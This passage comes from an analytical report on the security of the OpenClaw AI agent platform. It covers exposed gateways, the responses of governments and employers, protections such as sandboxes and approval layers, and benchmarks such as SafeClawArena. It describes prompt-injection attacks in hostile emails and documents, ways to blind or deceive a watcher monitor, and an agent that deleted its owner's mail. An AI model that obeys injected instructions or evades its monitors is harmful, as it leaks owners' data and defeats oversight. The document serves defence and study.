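In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight, Cruz describes how owners end up exposing a gateway that accepts only local connections by default. An owner who wants to reach the agent from anywhere rents a cheap server and opens the gateway to outside connections. The browser page then won't work over an insecure connection, and the frustrated owner looks for a way around the error.

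One common workaround is a reverse proxy, a second program that receives outside connections and passes them to the gateway. Every connection then appears to come from the computer OpenClaw runs on, so OpenClaw may let strangers in without a password. Another workaround is to turn off the check on which device is connecting. OpenClaw still required a password or token in that case, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a".

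The most widely repeated count comes from Bitsight. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports 679 exposed instances on 27 January and says the number "had climbed" to 31,674 by 8 February. Cruz explains that the total of more than 30,000 is cumulative, although TechTarget's wording suggests that 31,674 were online at once. The total includes every distinct instance that Bitsight saw during those days, even if its owner had since taken it offline, so it can only rise.

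The number of instances did grow, though. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, another company that scans the internet, found an increase from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. Censys searched for two of the program's earlier names, so it probably missed installations that had already switched to the new one.

Later counts were much higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances sharing 28,663 internet addresses. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, writes that the total had passed 135,000 by 12 February, a sharp jump from counts published the same day. New installations can hardly explain such a jump, so SecurityScorecard's scan was probably still finding older ones.

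By late March, estimates of the number of OpenClaw instances differed by a factor of about eight. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. But longform.social, an independent blog, gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March, based on a closer check of how each program responded. Maor's search may have included many results that were not working OpenClaw gateways.

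The blog compares the 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. The two companies used different methods, so the real change could have been much smaller or larger.

Some of the evidence people shared was wrong. Cruz recalls a popular map, said to show OpenClaw installations worldwide, that turned out to show terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

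### Reachable, vulnerable or compromised

A gateway is reachable if it responds when a stranger connects. It is vulnerable if the stranger could get in, perhaps because the owner chose a weak password or has not installed an update, and compromised once somebody has got in. Scans are good at finding reachable gateways, less good at identifying vulnerable ones, and poor at detecting compromised ones.

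Most of the instances Censys found still required a token before anyone could see or use the agent. This gives some protection, but a short password or an old version of the software can undo it. Techzine reported that OpenClaw had fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, but that most of the instances researchers had identified were running older versions.

Estimates of the share of OpenClaw deployments that are vulnerable vary even within one company's data. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says that 35.4% of observed deployments were vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same research says 63%. The magazine also reports that SecurityScorecard linked 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities, less than 4% of the 40,214. The company updated its public figures every 15 minutes and may have used "vulnerable" in more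 than one sense. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, cites more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances out of about 500,000, or 3%. That percentage is too low if the true total was much lower than 500,000, as the closer Censys count suggests.

Closing the gateway to the internet does not necessarily make its owner safe. The link that stole the gateway's token worked even on installations that accepted only local connections. Closing the gateway also does not limit an agent that already has too much access, as Yue's did.

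### Looking for victims

Cruz quotes a researcher who set up a decoy gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. More skilled ones ignored the model and connected directly to the gateway, where they tried to get past its login using commands that matched OpenClaw's real code.

Some owners had also left their credentials open to anyone. MITRE (2026), the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, records that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, some of which gave access to credentials and the ability to run commands. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that described hundreds of such pages leaking keys and tokens, possibly the same pages. The person known to have looked at them was a researcher rather than a thief.

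Evidence of criminal break-ins is weaker. SecurityScorecard connected 549 of the exposed instances it found to earlier breaches, and Infosecurity Magazine took this as a sign that attackers were already gaining access. But the earlier breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw. Cloud companies also reassign internet addresses, so some of the breaches could have affected a previous user of the same address. SecurityScorecard's warnings about botnets and cryptocurrency mining were predictions.

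Cheek (2026), a researcher at the security company Flare, makes the strongest claim. In *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, he writes that several groups were exploiting OpenClaw within 72 hours of its becoming popular. The methods he lists include malicious skills, so some victims may never have had an exposed gateway. Claw Times also reports that on 22 February someone called "fluffyduck" posted a listing on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data and access. It attributes the listing to OpenClaw's weaknesses, but a criminal's advertisement does not confirm a break-in.

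The public record contains many exposed gateways, some exposed credentials and very few identifiable victims. Other victims may be missing from it, because private owners have little reason to announce a break-in and may not notice one. An intruder who uses the agent to read mail looks much like the owner doing the same.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses that users described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Of 521 weaknesses, 35.3% concerned access, such as overly broad permissions, 18.4% concerned exposed information and 16.7% concerned injection. These are not rates of harm, because the Reddit posts contained about two weaknesses each and a post can describe a worry rather than a loss. They do suggest that people who run these agents worry about more than prompt injection, which gets much of the attention.

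### What governments did

In March 2026 Chinese authorities moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because they were worried about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. The same month, local governments in several of the country's technology and manufacturing centres announced support for companies building products around OpenClaw.

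Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* adds that a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session in early February, which thousands of people attended. The session took place about a month before the warnings to state employees, so it does not show that officials defied those warnings.

A government can keep agents away from state records and bank accounts and still want local firms to sell them to everyone else, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. But the restrictions suggest that Chinese officials did not yet trust ordinary installations with sensitive work.

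Techzine reports that Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity warned about OpenClaw's serious flaws and the extensive access it needs. Authorities from several countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance that treats autonomous agents as a critical route for attacks in 2026, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. Such advice can help a company's security team, but a student who installs an agent will probably never see it.

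### Bans and controlled trials at work

In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus as a security risk. By May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw, among its own staff. The trial does not necessarily mean that Nadella had changed his mind about the risk, because a company that controls the machines, accounts and updates is in a very different position from an employee who installs the program on their own.

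Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that one security vendor had found unauthorised use of OpenClaw at 22% of the organisations it monitored. The vendor's customers are not a random sample of employers, and a single developer using OpenClaw would be enough to put a company in the 22%. Still, the figure suggests that many security teams were dealing with agents they had not approved.

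The experts Infosecurity Magazine interviewed all opposed a general ban, although Kelley thought one might suit some organisations in highly regulated industries. Fernando Tucci of the security company Trend Micro called a blanket ban "lazy" and said it would lead people to hide their use of agents. TechTarget also recommends rules and supervision over a ban. Most of these people sell security products or advice, which companies need more if they allow agents. Their argument is still reasonable, because if employees ignore a ban, the company knows less about the agents they are using.

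Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's own security adviser, also favoured experiments, but with strict limits. He said he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business. He thought it acceptable to run one on its own machine, with its own email and messaging accounts, and to give it only the information it needs. An agent set up this way could delete its own mail, but not its owner's.

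Employers also need a way to stop an agent. About 58% of organisations say they monitor their AI agents, but only 37% say they can stop one when something goes wrong, according to figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cited by TechTarget. An organisation that can only monitor its agents would be in Yue's position during those three minutes, able to read about the damage as it happened but not to stop it.

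Claw Times reported in spring 2026 that OpenClaw had no central off switch, no management console for companies and no way to update many installations at once. An off switch controlled by the project would create its own risk, because anyone who took it over could interfere with every installation. But an employer could reasonably want an off switch for the agents on its own machines.

### Who is responsible?

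Headlines about these cases often call the agent "rogue" or say it "ran amok". This wording makes it easy to forget that a person gave it access to the inbox and that developers decided how it would handle a long conversation. Fortune (2026) discussed Yue's case in an article on "accountability laundering", a term for shifting blame from people to a machine.

TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security firm, argues that accountability stays with the people and organisations that granted the access. The agent cannot cover the loss from a mistaken transfer, and an apology from it would not settle the matter with a customer. The people and organisations that granted access do usually bear the loss, and OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims its authors' liability for damage.

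But the person who bears the loss is not always the one who could have prevented it. Yue could have tried the agent on a copy of her inbox or withheld permission to delete, but OpenClaw's developers could change what compaction kept and how quickly a message from her phone reached a running agent more easily than she could. If she is right about the cause, they share responsibility for the failure even if they owe her nothing under the licence.

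David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that the difficulty is determining whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. Luo's case falls between the two. He told the agent to join other platforms, but a human assistant given the same instruction would probably have asked before joining a dating site. The vaguer the instruction, the more the result depends on how the developers and the model's maker expect the agent to handle doubt. The dating site could also have asked each person to confirm a profile before publishing it.

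An employer has less choice than Luo did if an employee installs an agent without permission. The company may not have knowingly granted the agent any access. But if the agent leaks customers' data, those customers will expect the company to deal with the leak, even if it disciplines the employee for breaking its rules.

June Chong had even less control. She had not installed an agent, given one access or joined the site, so she could not have kept her photos off it. She wanted the profile removed. AFP contacted the company behind the site, the site itself and X, but none had replied when AFP published the story.

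## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

The same protections limit the damage whether an agent makes a mistake or follows instructions in a hostile email, because in both cases it acts through tools and accounts that someone gave it. Most of these protections also prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks.

A shop owner might run an OpenClaw agent on a laptop with the default permissions. The agent reads emails from customers and suppliers, answers routine questions, and runs a script that copies figures from invoices into a spreadsheet. Sometimes it installs a missing program or looks something up online. A hostile email could lead it to alter or delete files, send private files to a stranger by running a command, send them by ordinary email, or save a false rule that affects later work. The table shows what each protection would do by itself.

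| Protection | Altering files | Leaking files by command | Leaking files by email | Saving a false rule | Work the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools for commands or file writing | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Mostly prevented | The spreadsheet, installing programs |
| Approval of unlisted commands | Partly prevented | Owner decides | Possible | Possible | Unlisted commands while the owner is away |
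| Sandbox | Shared folders only | Shared folders only | Shared folders and the mailbox | Possible | Commands that need other files |
| No network access for commands | Possible | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Downloads and online lookups by command |
| Separate gateway, computer account and mailbox | Agent's own files only | Agent's own files only | That mailbox and the agent's files | Affects that agent only | Anything that needs the owner's other mail or files |
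| Secret storage | Possible | Possible, except for stored passwords | Possible, except for stored passwords | Possible | Little |
| Automated review | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Actions the reviewer wrongly stops |

Leaks by email are the hardest to prevent because sending email is part of the agent's job.

### Fewer tools

Removing a tool works no matter how persuasive the email is, because the model can't call a tool it doesn't have. If the owner stops the agent from running commands and writing files, it can still answer customers, but the owner has to fill in the spreadsheet.

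According to OpenClaw, an agent with messaging tools can by default send to other conversations and other messaging services, so a hostile email could lead it to post an invoice in a Slack channel. The operator can confine messages to the current service or conversation, but if the agent also answers email, the email's sender may get the invoice as a reply. To prevent that, the owner would have to limit the agent to writing drafts and personally send each one.

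### Asking a person first

Requiring approval lets the agent keep its tools. The owner could put the invoice script on a list of permitted commands and have OpenClaw ask before running any others, so an unexpected upload would trigger a prompt. An email sent with the mail tool would not trigger one, because these approvals cover only commands.

A list of permitted programs is easy to make too broad. Python, for example, can run any code that follows its name on the command line, so permitting Python permits almost everything. OpenClaw has a strict mode that asks about such commands every time and does not save an "always allow" answer for them. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* describes another problem, a flaw on Macs in which an entry such as `echo` also matched a different program with the same name. The flaw affected only operators who had turned the list on and entered a program's name without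 its location.

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) added an approval layer to OpenClaw and tested it in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*. The layer compared each tool call with a list of safe commands and 35 patterns of dangerous ones before the call ran. It also checked the command's apparent purpose and where it would run. Any call it rated medium risk or higher needed a person's approval, and the layer refused the call if nobody answered.

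The team ran 47 attack scenarios on each of six models. Without the layer, the share of attacks stopped ranged from 17% with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83% with Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the range was 19% to 92%. Across all six models, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that had succeeded without it, or about one in nine. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the layer did.

The layer caught so few attacks because it first had to identify a command as risky. It checked each call separately, so an attack split into several harmless-looking steps could pass. DeepSeek ran every disguised command in the test. Asking the user about every command not on an approved list would catch more attacks, but would also mean many more prompts.

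No real people approved or refused anything in these tests. Some of the 18 attacks might have succeeded if a busy owner had been answering.

### Sandboxes, networks and separate accounts

A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack even if nobody recognises it. When an operator turns sandboxing on, OpenClaw uses Docker containers by default and gives them no network access. If a hostile email led the shop's agent to run a command that deletes documents, the command could delete only files in the container. An upload would fail without a network connection.

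The invoice script needs the invoices, though, so the owner has to share that folder with the container. If the script has to update the spreadsheet, the agent must also be able to change files there, and a deceived agent could damage them. A backup that the agent cannot reach would make that damage much less serious.

Without a network, the agent's commands cannot download programs or contact online services. *Docker Sandbox*, from the documentation of Bilrost, a third-party project for running OpenClaw in a virtual machine, describes a compromise with two containers. Most tools run offline in one, while web search, page fetching and a GitHub tool run in the other, which has internet access. The agent can still do many useful tasks, but if deceived, it might still leak data through the connected tools, for example by putting the data in the address of a page it requests.

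The choice of sandbox also affects the network restriction. OpenClaw can run commands on another computer instead of in a local Docker container. This protects the laptop's files, but the other computer's settings then determine what the commands can contact, so an owner who switches from Docker could lose the restriction without noticing.

OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* lists three sandbox modes: `off`, `all`, and `non-main`, which sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. The owner's direct messages normally go to the main session. If the owner asks there for a summary of unread mail in `non-main` mode, the agent reads any hostile email outside the sandbox. An operator can also require a sandbox for sessions started by people with a certain role, even when the mode is `off`.

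The word "sandbox" sometimes describes a much weaker protection. Shan and colleagues used a designated folder, not a container, as their agents' sandbox and tested three ways of reaching files outside it. On average, the models and the approval layer stopped only 17% of these attempts. A request for a file outside the folder often looks innocent to a model. The team therefore recommends containers or virtual machines. Containers can also have flaws. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* described its own as "not a perfect security boundary".

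A container also doesn't change the agent's access to the mail account. If the mail tool is a plugin, it runs in the gateway, outside the container, and can send whatever the agent has read.

A separate account limits what the agent can read. The shop owner could use a separate address for business mail and run the agent on a separate gateway, under a computer account with no access to personal files. An impostor could then obtain business correspondence but not the owner's tax return. But the agent could no longer check the owner's private calendar before agreeing to a delivery time, and the owner would have another installation to update.

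### Keeping passwords from the model

A credential vault lets an agent use a password without exposing it to the model. The model receives only a placeholder, and the gateway substitutes the real password when a permitted tool call needs it. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw 2.0 masks requests for credentials to keep secrets out of the chat history and the context window. It can also fetch credentials through the password manager 1Password.

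A vault keeps passwords from the agent, so a deceived agent can't reveal them. But the agent can still use the accounts, for example to email an invoice to an impostor. A vault also doesn't protect passwords that people have written in ordinary emails or spreadsheets.

Log files can expose credentials that are hidden on screen. Niu and colleagues found that in OpenClaw versions from March 2026, the gateway hid known kinds of credentials on the screen but wrote them to its log in full. If the owner later asked the agent to check the log for a fault, the credentials could reappear in the chat.

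### A second model as a guard

An operator can have software answer some approval prompts. In OpenClaw's `auto` mode, listed commands run immediately and the rest go to an automated reviewer before any person sees them. This saves the operator some interruptions, but a harmful command could run if the reviewer misclassified it as routine.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to a second OpenClaw agent, called the Watcher. It does no work for the owner and reads a live record of what the first agent is doing. If a sequence of actions looks dangerous, the Watcher signals the first agent to pause and ask the owner to confirm. Because it sees the whole sequence, it is more likely than Shan and colleagues' layer to notice an attack split into small steps. For instance, it might notice that the mail agent opened last year's invoices right after a message from an unfamiliar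 address.

ClawKeeper also includes a plugin that checks settings and records activity, and written safety rules for the first agent. Liu and colleagues consider the written rules the weakest of the three parts, because they work only if the model follows them and because an attacker can tell the agent to delete them.

The team argues that a deceived agent cannot disable the Watcher, because the Watcher is a separate program. But the Watcher gets its information from plugins installed in the agent it supervises, so an attacker who disabled those plugins could leave it with nothing to review. The Watcher is also a language model that reads hostile text, so it could itself be deceived.

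Running the Watcher on the owner's computer takes about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw installation. Running it on a remote server avoids that load and lets a company supervise many agents at once, but the server then receives a record of everything they do.

### SafeClawArena

SafeClawArena, a set of 406 tests that Niu and colleagues published in June 2026, is the broadest comparison of how such protections perform together. The team ran it on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw with five models. Each test ran in a new container with a copy of the real platform, a working folder containing fake passwords and keys, and simulated Google services.

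The tests fall into four groups based on the security principles the team borrowed from ordinary computers. There are 100 on malicious skills and plugins, 60 on persistent state, 146 on data that leaves the agent's control and 100 on hostile instructions in documents. In one of the document tests, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the document contains a note meant to make it delete a different one.

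Every fake credential contained a unique code. After each run, a program searched for those codes in nine places, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. Searching for exact text is more consistent than asking a model to judge the result, but it would miss a credential that the agent had scrambled. For persistent state, the program checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart and changed the agent's later behaviour. For documents, it checked whether the agent had followed the document's instructions instead of the user's.

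The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

At least 48 of these "attack" tests contain no hostile text, only an ordinary request from the user. For example, the user may ask to see a project's settings, and the test counts it as a leak if the agent shows the passwords among them. These cases matter to an owner, but they measure carelessness rather than resistance to an attacker.

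NemoClaw did little better than OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues say it adds protection by running the gateway and the agent's tools under different user accounts. That helps if a tool tries to interfere with the gateway. But in most of the tests, the fake passwords were in the agent's own working folder, where it had permission to read them. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a NemoClaw installation whose owner has also set tight limits on files and network addresses.

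### What SeClaw gave up

SeClaw is a smaller variant of OpenClaw with extra security features. They include an optional Docker sandbox, checks on skills and on the agent's output, separate context for each messaging channel, and a second model that screens incoming text. SeClaw reduced the attack rate from about 70% to 22% with GPT-5.4, but left it almost unchanged with Opus 4.6.

Part of the improvement came from SeClaw having fewer features, most clearly in 26 tests. It does not load plugins that come inside skills, so all 20 malicious plugin attacks failed on it, while all 20 succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model. SeClaw also lacks the settings that six other attacks tried to change.

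The share of the improvement that the missing features could explain varies widely by model. With GPT-5.4, 283 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 89 on SeClaw, and the missing features account for at most 13% of that drop of 194. With Gemini 3 Flash, the number of successful attacks fell by only 25, and the missing features could explain the whole drop. Averaged over the five models, they account for at most about a third of the improvement.

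SeClaw's active defences can't be credited with all of the remaining difference, because SeClaw also cleared the agent's context between tasks, the team connected to it differently, and nobody switched the defences on and off one at a time. For the attacks that SeClaw's skill permission checks were meant to stop, the attacks' average success rate was 28 points lower on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. The difference was only 6 points for attacks targeted by its screening of incoming text and 1 point for those targeted by its memory checks.

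For Opus 4.6, the total combines two opposite changes. SeClaw eliminated the 20 plugin attacks, but other successful attacks rose from 69 to 85. Niu and colleagues explain part of the pattern with an example about notifications. On OpenClaw, the model writes a notification as free text and can leave out a password. SeClaw uses a form with a required field for the content, and some models put the password in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had often hidden passwords on OpenClaw, did worse on SeClaw in the persistent-state and document tests.

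However, Opus 4.6 did better with SeClaw on another of the paper's measures, which gives partial credit and treats a stolen database password as worse than a stolen chat token. Its overall score on this scale, where 1 means no harm, rose from 0.69 to 0.85. In the data-leak tests, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.94, even though the share of those attacks counted as successful also rose, from 8% to 17%. On OpenClaw, Opus had apparently leaked some credentials in many tests that did not count as successful attacks.

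A careful model did not protect against every harmful script. In one group of 20 tests on NemoClaw, the user asked the agent to run a program that came with a skill, which secretly collected passwords when run. Opus 4.6 ran the program in 16 tests and GPT-5.4 in 8. Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus did worse because it was better at following the user's instructions.

SafeClawArena measures security but not how much useful work the agents finish. In a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, agents completed about half of their owners' tasks on SeClaw and roughly three quarters on OpenClaw. An agent that does less has fewer chances to leak anything, which may explain some of SeClaw's low attack rates.

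The exact percentages are already dated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models, and the team tested the March version of OpenClaw, long before version 2.0. The result for malicious plugins is likely to stay accurate longer, because a plugin runs inside the gateway and can steal a password before the model reads anything.

### Why other tests give different numbers

ClawKeeper's results look much better than SeClaw's. Liu and colleagues report that ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of attacks in each of seven categories. Seven competing security tools stopped 45% to 70% of attacks in the categories they covered, and none covered more than three.

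The test was much narrower, with 140 attacks on one model, GLM-5. Each category had 20 attacks, so the difference between 85% and 90% is one attack. The team reports no results for OpenClaw without any security tool. Shan and colleagues found that models alone stopped from 17% to 83% of attacks, so GLM-5 may have refused many of the 140 by itself. ClawKeeper's lead over the other tools is better evidence that it adds protection, though the same team designed the tool and the test.

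Two people judged each ClawKeeper run and counted a defence as successful only if it did not interfere with legitimate work. But every case contained an attack, so the results do not show how often ClawKeeper would stop the shop's agent on a normal day. That would probably decide whether the owner kept ClawKeeper switched on.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw with five Chinese products based on it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. Its 205 tests follow the stages of a break-in, from gathering information to disrupting a business. SafeClawArena assumes an honest user, but many of these tests examine whether an agent will carry out a hostile request presented as debugging or a permissions check. Those tests are more relevant to an agent that strangers can command than to one that only reads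 strangers' email.

Agents were most often vulnerable to information-gathering attacks, which had an average success rate above 65%. A request to list a computer's accounts could come from an administrator or an intruder, so a model has little reason to refuse it. An operator could reduce the risk by removing the agent's access to that information, but the agent could then no longer help with ordinary maintenance.

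The study supports SafeClawArena's finding that the platform matters as well as the model. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to move from one computer to another succeeded 67% of the time on KimiClaw and 8% on OpenClaw. Those percentages could come from as few as 12 tests on each platform, with eight successes on KimiClaw and one on OpenClaw, so the exact gap is uncertain. KimiClaw's web page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, but an attacker can avoid this simple automated review by choosing other words.

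Some of the study's other figures do not allow a fair comparison of platforms. For example, QClaw revealed credentials in 86% of the relevant tests and OpenClaw in 29%, but QClaw was running Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenClaw was running Kimi K2.5.

None of these studies tested NanoClaw, which runs its agents inside containers and has much less code than OpenClaw. Less code leaves fewer places for ordinary coding mistakes, and containers protect the owner's other files. Neither stops an agent from misusing the mail account it needs for its work. The hidden memory attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested also succeeded on NanoClaw.

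### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw leaves most of these protections, including command approvals and the sandbox, for the operator to turn on.

OpenClaw calls its defaults "conservative" and tells operators who keep them that they are "in good shape". This is a fair description of who can reach the agent, since a normal installation accepts only local connections and most channels block strangers until the operator approves them. However, the ready-made container images accept outside connections by default, so an owner who uses one for extra safety needs to make sure the gateway requires a password or token.

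It poorly describes what the agent can do once a message gets through. OpenClaw explains the lack of approval prompts as a choice for a single trusted operator, calling it "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Someone who installs an agent to run commands presumably does not want to confirm each one.

That reasoning works for an agent that reads only its owner's messages. The shop's agent also reads mail from strangers, so even an entirely trustworthy owner could lose the invoices.

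KiloClaw, which is based on OpenClaw, blocks all commands on the host until the operator lists the permitted ones. A new operator has to do some setup before the agent can run anything, but also learns which commands the agent needs.

Sophos, a security company, argues in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that OpenClaw is safe only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. This would protect the shop very well, but the agent could not answer customers' emails without access to them. Sophos was writing for businesses, which buy its security products. Its standard makes more sense for a company with many customers' records than for someone who wants an agent to sort recipes.

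Version 2.0 kept the sandbox off but reduced several risks. According to TechSpot, it limits which folders an agent can use and shows where a plugin comes from before the user installs it. One-time approvals for automated tasks now expire if the task's behaviour changes. If the shop owner approved a nightly job that updates the spreadsheet, the approval would expire once the job started doing something else.

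Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* is more critical of the new privacy and sharing features. When an owner withdraws someone's access to a shared session, the page may briefly still show the session as available. Incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal history and memory, but the model provider still receives every message and the agent's tools can still write files. Whoever runs the gateway can also watch the conversation live.

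To start faster, the browser app stores part of the conversation history unencrypted in the browser's profile. Someone who shares the computer might be able to read it, even if the owner has secured the gateway.

The upgrade is also hard to reverse. OpenClaw 2.0 moves stored conversations into a database. An owner who goes back to an older version that stores them in files must first restore the old records, and conversations started after the upgrade will not appear there. Help Net Security advises making and checking a backup before upgrading.
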